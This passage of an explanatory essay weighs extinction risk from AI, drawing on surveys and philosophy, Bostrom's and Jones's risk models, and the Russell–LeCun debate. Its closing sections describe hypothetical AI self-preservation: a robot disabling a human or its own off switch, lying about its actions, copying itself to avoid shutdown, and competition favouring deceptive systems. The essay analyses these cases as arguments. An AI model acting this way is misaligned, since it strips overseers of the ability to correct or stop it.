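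The result depends on the survivors' chance of recovering as well as on the value of unborn people. If the survivors had only a 20% chance of ever rebuilding, the war that kills 99% would already destroy 80% of humanity's expected future, and killing the remaining 1% would destroy only the other 20%. When the future is so large that it outweighs the deaths, killing the last 1% is the greater loss only if recovery is more likely than not. A person could therefore share all of Parfit's values and still disagree with him because she thinks a few scattered survivors would probably die out.

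### What people say about the last step

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on the British and American public and on Oxford students, with a reported total of 2,507 participants. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and the 99% with 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. Participants who chose the second difference count as judging extinction uniquely bad.

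The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the scenario. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. In a third, the researchers kept the original wording but asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of people but not from extinction. In the last, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even after a catastrophe that killed 80%.

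| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answer without further prompting. But few people needed to be numb to give that answer. A catastrophe that kills 80% of eight billion people takes 6.4 billion lives, and killing the rest takes 1.6 billion, so anyone who only counted deaths would choose the step from zero to 80%. Numbing would make that choice easier. With the exponent of 0.32, the first step would seem more than 13 times as large as the step from 80% to 100%, rather than four times.

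The question about zebras tests whether people focus on the dead because they feel for them. Schubert and colleagues reasoned that participants would feel less for zebras and so pay more attention to the species, and the higher share for zebras fits that reasoning. It also fits a simpler explanation. Conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals as species that might die out, while hardly anyone thinks of humans that way.

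If everyone were sterilised, humanity would go extinct without anyone being killed. Describing the catastrophe this way doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The American share rose by only 10 points, and a difference at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time by chance alone (p = 0.059), just above the usual limit of 5%. The effect may therefore be smaller in the US, or absent. Sterilisation would still harm the living, because billions of people who wanted children would never have them. That may be why most participants in both countries still thought the step to 80% was worse.

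The long-term prompt added no deaths to the scenario and did not describe how good the future would be, yet it also doubled the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to neglect the long term unless someone reminds them of it. But some participants may have already thought about the long term and assumed that a world that had lost 80% of its people would never recover. For them, the prompt would have changed that factual belief.

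The utopian version comes closest to testing Parfit's values, since it specifies whether humanity recovers and how good its future is. Most people then agreed with him, but 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans who answered judged the step to 80% worse, as they should if they thought that only harm to the living mattered. The version is an imperfect test of how people value future happiness, because its description of extinction also said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Some participants may have minded that loss more than the absence of future people.

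Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They recruited them through a newsletter and groups related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of these participants, 86% found extinction uniquely bad under the original wording and 95% did in the utopian version. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate people to take up the cause. People could also learn it afterwards, since Parfit's argument is well known in those circles.

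The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the original wording. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world, but the researchers did not ask them the second question.

People who do not find extinction uniquely bad still care whether it happens. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and respondents rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 out of 7 on average. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint of 4. Parfit's argument depends on a firm yes to something like that question,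 at least for people in the distant future, and the public does not seem to have a firm view.

Schubert, in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describes lay views on extinction as relatively unstable, partly because few people have thought about it. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence that Parfit was right, since careful people can also be wrong, but it suggests that some of the other participants might change their minds if they thought about it longer.

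### Whether the lost future counts

Suppose that everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last people died peacefully at ninety. Some philosophers see nothing bad in this. They think extinction is bad only because of the pain, fear and lost years of life that people suffer in dying. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible, but only because no other could kill so many. Many of these philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and a child who is never conceived is not such a person.

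The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who never exists cannot object to anything, and she argues that the end of civilisation does not in itself wrong any particular person. But living people can object to an early or painful death, and to the distress of knowing that humanity is about to end. On her account, engineers who recklessly built a machine that killed everyone would wrong the eight billion people who died, but not the trillions who might have lived later.

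Other philosophers think extinction is bad both because people would die and because of what would be lost afterwards. For Parfit, the main loss was the good that later generations could enjoy and achieve. But someone can think the later loss matters without adding up future lives. Extinction would leave science unfinished and end music, friendship and jokes. It might also remove the only beings in the universe who can do something because it is right.

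The two camps would disagree about some ways AI could end humanity. If a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, persuaded everyone by honest argument to stop having children, people who count only the harm of dying would have no complaint, but those who also count the lost future would see an enormous tragedy. Both camps would be horrified if the system released a deadly virus instead. Both would probably also object if it killed everyone painlessly in their sleep, as long as they thought that death harms the person who dies. Nearly all warnings about AI concern something like the virus, which people can want to prevent without caring about unborn generations.

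A third camp thinks that a world without people would be better, although most of its members oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that we will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after we die. A cancer researcher might lose heart because her cure would come too late, and a couple might see no point in having a baby. Scheffler thinks even people without children would find that much of what they do had lost its meaning. This loss would harm living people, so someone with a person-affecting view can count it.

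That harm occurs only if people see the end coming, so a superintelligence that killed everyone without warning would not take away anyone's reason to work before they died. But Scheffler also argues that to value something is partly to want it to last. A woman who has spent 40 years restoring a forest wants it to stand after her death, even though she will never know if it does. She could therefore regret the end of everything she values without adding up the happiness of people who might have lived.

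#### The infertility pill

The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a hard case for those who count only the harm of dying. Everyone alive could take a pill that makes their own life as good as possible but leaves them unable to have children. Roberts (2025) assigns numbers to the case in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* Without the pill, each living person has a well-being of 8, and many later people have a well-being of 10. If everyone takes it, each living person has 10 and nobody comes afterwards. Everyone who ever exists in that case is better off because of the pill, yet many people are appalled by the idea of taking it.

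The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst outcome that could realistically happen, infers that the pill must be bad because of the people who would never exist. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to conceive a child who would certainly have a miserable life. McMahan argues that if a child's future misery is a reason not to conceive her, then a child's future happiness should be a reason to conceive her.

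Roberts accepts a good deal of this. She agrees that people who might exist matter for their own sake, and that coming into existence with a good life benefits a person. But she proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts, while the happy child's loss does not, because she never exists in the outcome where she misses out. By the same reasoning, parents have no duty to have a third child, but they must look after one if they do.

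Roberts's distinction answers McMahan's comparison by giving a reason to treat the two children differently. It does not show that the pill is harmless, and Roberts claims only that it is credible and that McMahan cannot assume it is false without assuming what he wants to prove. Scheffler's work suggests another reason to be wary of the case. Readers probably imagine the last generation living with empty schools and despair, even though Glover stipulates that everyone's life is as good as possible. Some of their horror may be for these living people, and that part would not show that unborn people count.

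#### When the future outweighs the present

Those who count the lost future have a different problem, because it can outweigh everything else. Roberts worries that if extinction is the worst outcome, it might be worth avoiding even if that means terrible harm to the people who do exist. On Bostrom's estimate of 10 million billion future lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives on average, more than the world's present population. Someone who simply added up lives would let five billion people die today to achieve that reduction.

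One reply is that it can be wrong to sacrifice people even for a better outcome. A doctor may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, and the same rule would forbid killing five billion people for the sake of a future that someone estimates to be large enough to outweigh their deaths. Another reply is that the loss from extinction need not grow with the number of future lives it prevents. The end of science or of all love might be one great loss, about as bad whether humanity would have lasted another million years or another billion. But anyone who accepts this second reply can't use Bostrom's number to show that the last step is a million times worse. They have to judge how the end of science and love compares with the deaths of 7.92 billion people, and they may reasonably conclude that the deaths are worse.

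### Why genocide can provoke more outrage

Some people who would not tolerate any risk of genocide seem fairly relaxed about extinction, although extinction would kill every member of every ethnic group. It is unclear how common this is. Even if only a few people react this way, their reaction is puzzling, because counting deaths and caring about the future should both make extinction seem worse. Scope insensitivity might explain why extinction seems only slightly worse than genocide, but not why it would seem less bad.

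One hypothesis is that people expect every loss to be somebody else's gain. A genocide fits this expectation because one group destroys another and takes its houses and land. If everyone dies, no group gains, so someone who sees the world as a contest between groups might feel that nothing important has changed. This is speculation without data, and it can't be the full explanation, because people readily see that an earthquake is bad even though nobody benefits from it.

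A genocide also has a culprit. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judge humans largely by their intentions, and those who organise a genocide want their victims dead. In most stories about extinction from AI, nobody wants it to happen, so it may seem more like a flood than a murder. But people are also furious with drunk drivers who kill someone unintentionally, and those who believe that AI companies are knowingly gambling with everyone's lives often feel the same fury.

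Or people may object to the unfairness of singling out a group. The killers in Rwanda picked out their victims for being Tutsi, which insulted the victims as well as killing them, and the killers lived to enjoy what they had taken. Extinction would treat everyone alike, but that is a poor excuse for it, since a captain who drowns all his passengers has behaved no better than one who drowns half of them.

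Familiarity probably matters too. Most adults have seen photographs of genocide and heard survivors speak, but they know extinction from dinosaurs and films. They also know that armies or courts have sometimes stopped the killers, so outrage about a genocide can seem useful. Outrage at an asteroid would achieve nothing, and people who think AI is equally unstoppable may see no point in being angry about it.

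Outrage is a poor measure of how bad people think something is. Someone can be angrier about one murder than about a flood that drowned a thousand people, and still think the flood was worse and want the government to spend more on preventing floods. To learn why extinction provokes less anger, researchers would have to change one feature at a time. They could describe a sect that kills everyone, including its own members. If outrage depends only on having a culprit, people should be as outraged by the sect as by a genocide, but if it also requires someone to gain from the killing, they should be much less outraged. To test whether unfairness matters, researchers could compare a dictator who kills a million people from one ethnic group with one who kills a million people at random.

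## Taking the risk because everyone dies anyway

People can hate the thought of dying and still think a risk of extinction is worth taking. Without some extraordinary advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades. The argument is that if AI might cure ageing, the chance that it kills everyone soon must be weighed against the near certainty that everyone will otherwise die a little later.

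In the mortality argument, every lost year of life is a real loss, and the gamble is worth taking only because it could gain more years than it risks. If AI could not lengthen anyone's life, the argument would not justify even a tiny chance of extinction. This differs from being resigned to death. Someone who says "we all have to go sometime" may mean that it hardly matters when, which would give him little reason to look before crossing the road or to want a cure for ageing.

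### The simplest gamble

Suppose a woman has r years left without AI and would have L years if AI succeeds, but there is a probability p that AI kills everyone at once. She can expect r years if nobody builds it and (1 − p) × L years if somebody does. The gamble therefore raises her expected years when

p < 1 − r/L.

If she has 40 years left and success would give her 80, she gains on average as long as the risk is below 50%. If success would give her 1,000 years, that threshold rises to 96%.

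Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the same model. He sets r at 40, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth worldwide (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He sets L at 1,400, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The highest risk worth taking is then 97%, and it is still 33% if AI adds only 20 years. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks his life for nothing.

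The value of L is a guess, but the threshold stays high even if the guess is much too high. Suppose a superintelligence that does not kill us has only a one in ten chance of giving everyone 1,000 years, and otherwise leaves us with the usual 40. The average is then 136 years, and the threshold is still 71%.

The acceptable risk depends much more on who gets the extra years. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. That would raise the world's average lifespan by about four and a half hours, and the acceptable risk would drop to roughly one in 80,000. Another reader objected that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few people used AI to enslave everyone else forever, many of the survivors might wish it had killed them, and the formula doesn't account for that outcome.

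### Launching now or later

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it. But for many people who want a pause, the question is how long to wait, because they want the pause to end once somebody can show that the technology is safe. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

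About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If a launch today would kill everyone with probability p and otherwise cure ageing, it would give each person due to die in the next year a 1 − p chance of being saved. Among people now alive, a year's delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it cuts p by more than about 0.75% × (1 − p). If p is 20%, the break-even cut is 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%. In a population of eight billion, that cut would save an expected 48 million lives, the same number the delay would lose.

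This rule assumes that researchers use the year to make AI safer, that no other disaster happens while they work, and that a cure would reach everyone. It also assumes that the people who die during the delay would have gained as many years as anyone else, but most of them are old. If AI could halt ageing but not reverse it, an 85-year-old would gain far fewer years than a child, so delay would take away fewer years of life than the rule implies.

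Bostrom works out the best waiting time in more detail. He assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one, and that the initial risk p₀ shrinks at a steady rate s. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is then

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. For a risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A 20% risk that falls at the same pace is worth a wait of only eight months, and a 5% risk is not worth any wait. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done, while very slow progress can make waiting pointless.

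These short waits depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years. But real death rates stay low for decades and then climb steeply. If 2.5% of people died this year, about 550,000 would die each day, more than three times the toll he cites in his introduction. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by two percentage points. That is about the smallest cut that would make a year's delay worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but at the real rate a cut of 0.6 points would be enough.

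Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk would be 6%. The right figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the wait would still be years. Even with this correction, a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year would not be worth any wait. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found a separate error in Bostrom's table of waiting times. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

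In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it directly. He concludes that developers should move quickly until they can build such a system, then usually pause for some months or a few years before they release it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says a pause could backfire if it came too early, drove the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or became a permanent ban. People would go on dying during such a pause, and AI might be no safer at the end.

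### Why longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth

AI might also make people much richer, but greater wealth justifies far less risk than longer life does, at least on the assumptions economists usually make. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures a person's well-being from her yearly consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

with log c in place of the last term when γ is 1. The number γ, her risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value to her. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This is based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000.

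If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, then ū has to be 7 and the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. Well-being today is 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Someone with these preferences has little reason to risk her life for money, however much AI might produce.

Jones compares a world without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, with a world that adopts AI and immediately faces a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

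| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

All these figures follow from his formulas. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk, but halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises the acceptable risk with 10% growth from 4.9% to 29.0%. Most of that 29.0% comes from the longer lives, since the acceptable risk would still be almost 26% if AI halved the death rate and added no growth. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. In his model, a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from a discount for coming later, whereas extra wealth is worth less the more people already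 have.

Risk aversion matters a lot when AI's only benefit is higher consumption. In a simpler version, Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If risk aversion (γ) is 1, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best never to start for both values of γ.

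Jones says he made up the yearly risks as illustrations, and the halved death rate is also an assumption. He does not model the option of waiting until AI is safer, so his 29.0%, like Bostrom's 97%, applies to a choice between developing AI now and never developing it.

### What the sums leave out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, and so leaves out the loss of future generations. When the paper was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one critic called it "deeply sociopathic" to base society's decisions on such a view. The critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible position, so its implications are worth knowing.

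Counting future people can weaken or strengthen the case for the gamble, depending on what AI brings. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. If a society adds up years of life across all generations, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%, just as it does for one person in the simplest gamble.

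That holds only if the alternative is never to build AI. If the alternative is to build it ten years later, someone born in 2300 gets the longer life either way and gains only from the lower risk. Even slight concern for such people therefore favours waiting. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested this with Bostrom's formula, assuming people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Those now alive could still expect about 1,000 more years each. The reader used Bostrom's high death rate, so the shift comes entirely from concern for others.

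The simplest gamble also assumes that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the next one. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die on the spot. If people count each year as worth 3% less than the one before, his threshold of 97% drops to about 44%. He also tries a formula from health economics in which extra years gradually lose value. Even on that formula, a man with 40 years left who did not discount later years would accept up to a 40% chance of dying tonight for the chance to live another 80, a gamble many people would surely refuse.

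Some people even think that a life is complete at about 70, so more years would add little. Bostrom replies that they are probably thinking of the pain and loneliness that often come with old age, which a real cure would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, though it doesn't show how much they would value living past 400.

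Expected years also don't distinguish between many separate deaths and the death of everyone. If eight billion people each had an operation with a 10% death rate, 800 million would die and the rest would survive. A 10% chance of extinction gives each person the same odds, but either everyone survives or nobody does. Jones treats the two as equal but acknowledges that many people do not, and their view could justify accepting less risk than the levels in his table.

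One reader objected that almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, yet Bostrom's simplest model treats this as equivalent to a 97% chance of extinction. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge killing people at random differently from letting technology advance.

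### Gambling with other people's lives

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. People tolerate such imposed risks far less readily than risks they choose. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes, as if a planner could decide for her when to operate. She may want her children to live happily, or the world not to end, more than she wants to live for centuries herself. Bostrom replied that people can weigh the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it.

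The stakes also differ between people. Suppose success would let everyone live another 100 healthy years. An 80-year-old woman with nine years left gains on average if the risk is below 91%, but a ten-year-old boy with 70 years left gains only if it is below 30%. A launch with a 50% risk would raise her expected remaining years from nine to 50 but cut his from 70 to 50, and he is too young to consent.

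Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from faster AI development, and argues that a society which gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. His argument works only if any resulting cure reaches the poor, who have the least influence over the companies that would own it. People's opinions also don't depend only on their age. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that at 58 he fears AI may kill him before he is 65, and that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

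People who care mainly about their own survival may also accept more risk than is good for humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he found that selfish actors should accept even more. An ageing executive who hoped to live for ever could therefore rationally take a risk that would be reckless from everyone else's point of view.

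Defenders reply that nobody has consented to a delay either. About 31 million people would die during a six-month pause, and if AI could have prevented most of those deaths, the people who voted for the pause would share responsibility for them. The 80-year-old could fairly say that her neighbours were sacrificing her for their own safety. Young people want their parents and grandparents to live, just as old people worry about their grandchildren, and Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

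The two complaints are not quite equal. People killed by a launch would lose lives they already had, through the act of someone who knew the danger. The 80-year-old would die of natural causes, having lost the chance of a cure that does not yet exist. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save. But a ban does more than fail to save her, because it stops others from trying.

Since no choice will get everyone's consent, the best anyone can offer is a fair way to decide. A public vote would at least include the people at risk, except children. Voters might reject the gamble, since more people in the *Politico* poll wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. A company that launches without any such decision can't justify itself by saying the gamble was good for people on average, just as a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation was a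 good idea.

### Reminders of death

Anyone who argues that we will all die anyway also reminds listeners of their own deaths. According to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, such reminders change people's judgments. It holds that people manage their fear of death by clinging to their self-worth and to beliefs that will outlast them, such as religion or patriotism. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something harmless. All of them then judge a person who praises or criticises their country.

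According to the theory, thinking about death can make people either more careful or more reckless. Orit Taubman-Ben-Ari, Victor Florian and Mario Mikulincer reported in 1999 that reminders of death made young Israelis more willing to drive recklessly if their self-esteem depended partly on their driving. Showing daring may have helped them cope with the fear. If people respond to AI in the same way, a programmer who is proud of building it might take bigger risks after a funeral, while someone who is proud of protecting her family might become more cautious.

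But the basic effect may not exist. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. They tested 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the result, whether or not the theory's experts had helped to design the test. Pyszczynski and two colleagues argued that the effect did appear among laboratories that had followed the experts' advice and recruited enough people. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data in many ways and found that most analyses counted against an effect.

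The driving studies measured something else, so this failure does not refute them, but they rest on the same theory and other researchers need to repeat them. None of these experiments dealt with a risk of extinction, so there is no good evidence that thinking about death makes people more or less willing to accept one. Even if fear of dying draws some people to the mortality argument, the argument could still be right, just as a patient who chooses heart surgery out of fear may be right to have it.

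## Whether machines would have a motive to harm us

Weighing longer lives against extinction makes sense only if there is a real chance that AI would kill everyone. Many people think there isn't, because they can't see why a machine would want to. Some prominent scientists reason similarly.

### The argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history. Among our primate ancestors, cleverness helped individuals gain rank and leave more children. But in their view, intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, that can be useful without creating a desire to dominate. Among clever animals, female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. Males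 of both species sometimes fight over females, which suggests to them that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar complaint four years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), writing that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), he compared the fear of AI to worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize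 our cattle.

The argument depends on four claims:

- People want to dominate because natural selection favoured that wish, and intelligence alone does not produce it.
- Natural selection has not shaped AI systems.
- An AI system will therefore have only the goals that its designers intend.
- A system will not overpower people unless it has a drive to dominate or an instinct to survive.

The least controversial claim is that intelligence does not entail a desire for power. Two equally clever people can want different things, and a chess program that beats every human has no desire to govern them. Bostrom, who has long warned about AI, also holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. He disagrees with Zador, LeCun and Pinker about what a very capable system would do to achieve a goal that has nothing to do with power.

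If all four claims are true, the only remaining danger is misuse. Zador and LeCun expect people to turn AI into weapons, but say that even in the worst case the robots will remain under our command. The introduction to Pinker's later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the danger lay in what people make of the machine rather than in the machine itself. Many of the Americans who told Quinnipiac they feared human misuse more than autonomous AI would probably agree.

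### How a harmless goal could make people an obstacle

The main argument that machines would have a motive to harm us does not depend on evolution or feelings. Suppose an AI system has a goal only in the sense that it predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one that best serves that goal. It can do nothing more for the goal once somebody switches it off, so actions that keep it running will usually serve the goal better. So will actions that gain money, computing power or information, since these help with most goals. Actions that stop people from changing the goal will also serve it, because a system with a new goal would no longer work towards the old one.

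An AI system may pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding interference, because they help it reach some other goal. People can switch the system off, take its resources or retrain it, so it has a reason to remove their power to interfere unless its goal also gives it a reason not to harm them. This may be true even of a system built only to run a warehouse.

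In a public Facebook discussion of the 2019 article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued to LeCun that a robot could have reason to harm a human without hatred or an instinct for survival. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will interfere.

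Zador doubted that this plan would be best in the real world, where people retaliate and could also build robots to protect themselves. Whether he is right depends on two probabilities. If the robot leaves the human alone, it fails with probability q, the chance that she switches it off. If it attacks her, it fails with probability r, the chance that somebody stops it as a result. A robot that cares only about coffee does better by attacking when

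r < q.

Russell's button always works, so r is zero and any value of q above zero is enough. For a real kitchen robot, q might be 1% and r 90%, so it would do much better to leave her alone. But r should fall as machines become more capable. The same robot with the same goal could therefore become dangerous as it grows stronger, so its good behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

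The researcher Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, found the exchange confused. In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he writes that the two sides should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is a system's best policy, or one it learns, given its surroundings and possible goals. That probability could be high. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a system choose among ten others. If each of the 11 outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is best in ten cases out of 11. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. But developers do not pick goals at random, and LeCun relied on this in his answer to Russell.

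### Who sets the goals

LeCun understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it a moronic goal with no safeguards. He compared safeguards to the brakes that keep cars from killing people. He also said the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Designers could add new terms to its goal whenever it behaved badly, much as parents and lawmakers correct people, and this would be easier with a machine because they could alter the goal directly. If that failed, they could build a second AI whose only job was to stop the first. He expected the second to win if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

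He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. Orangutans do show that a clever creature need not seek power, but a machine may not resemble them if engineers train it to finish long tasks despite obstacles.

Safeguards would change the robot's choice. If it gains one point for the coffee and loses a thousand for injuring anyone, it will not attack. But a penalty for injury does not stop it from locking the kitchen door, lying about what it is doing or disabling its own off switch. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he said that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around the switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

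LeCun's rejoinder holds only if designers express what they want correctly or notice their mistake while they can still fix it. He and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook, which had once built its system to maximise clicks. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong goal. LeCun answered that the company had noticed the side effects and changed the goal, as engineers do with any technology. Both descriptions are fair, but Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the change. A more capable system with the wrong goal would have an instrumental reason to prevent such a change, so correcting mistakes as they appear could fail when people need it most.

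The developers of today's language models don't write a goal into them. They adjust a huge network until its answers score well. They can see what the system does in tests, but its inner workings are largely opaque to them, and they can't read off what it is aiming at, if anything. LeCun's confidence that engineers could edit a machine's goal directly doesn't fit systems of this kind. In 2019 he could also say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but companies now sell agents that carry out plans of many steps on their own.

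Pinker also weakens his version of the rejoinder by insisting that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In Popular Science, he calls the disaster scenarios self-refuting, partly because they assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions. He says that intelligence includes understanding a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals. But a con man understands what his victim wants and cheats him anyway. By Pinker's own reasoning, a superintelligent machine could understand what its designers meant and still pursue whatever goals its training had instilled.

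Pinker and LeCun add that people could physically attack a machine that misbehaved. Pinker recalls that in the film *2001* an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, had already complained that people who propose to "switch them off" talk as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that. A physical attack might still work on a machine that runs on a single computer in a locked room, but the idea is less reassuring if the machine has had time to copy itself elsewhere.

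During the exchange, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. If that is right, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable at least as much as about how large the risk is. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

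### Breeding and going feral

Other critics dispute the claim that natural selection has not shaped AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armies is a form of natural selection, and that it will favour selfish and deceptive AI systems as it has favoured selfish animals. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that this competition is a form of natural selection but does not accept that it will favour selfish and deceptive systems.

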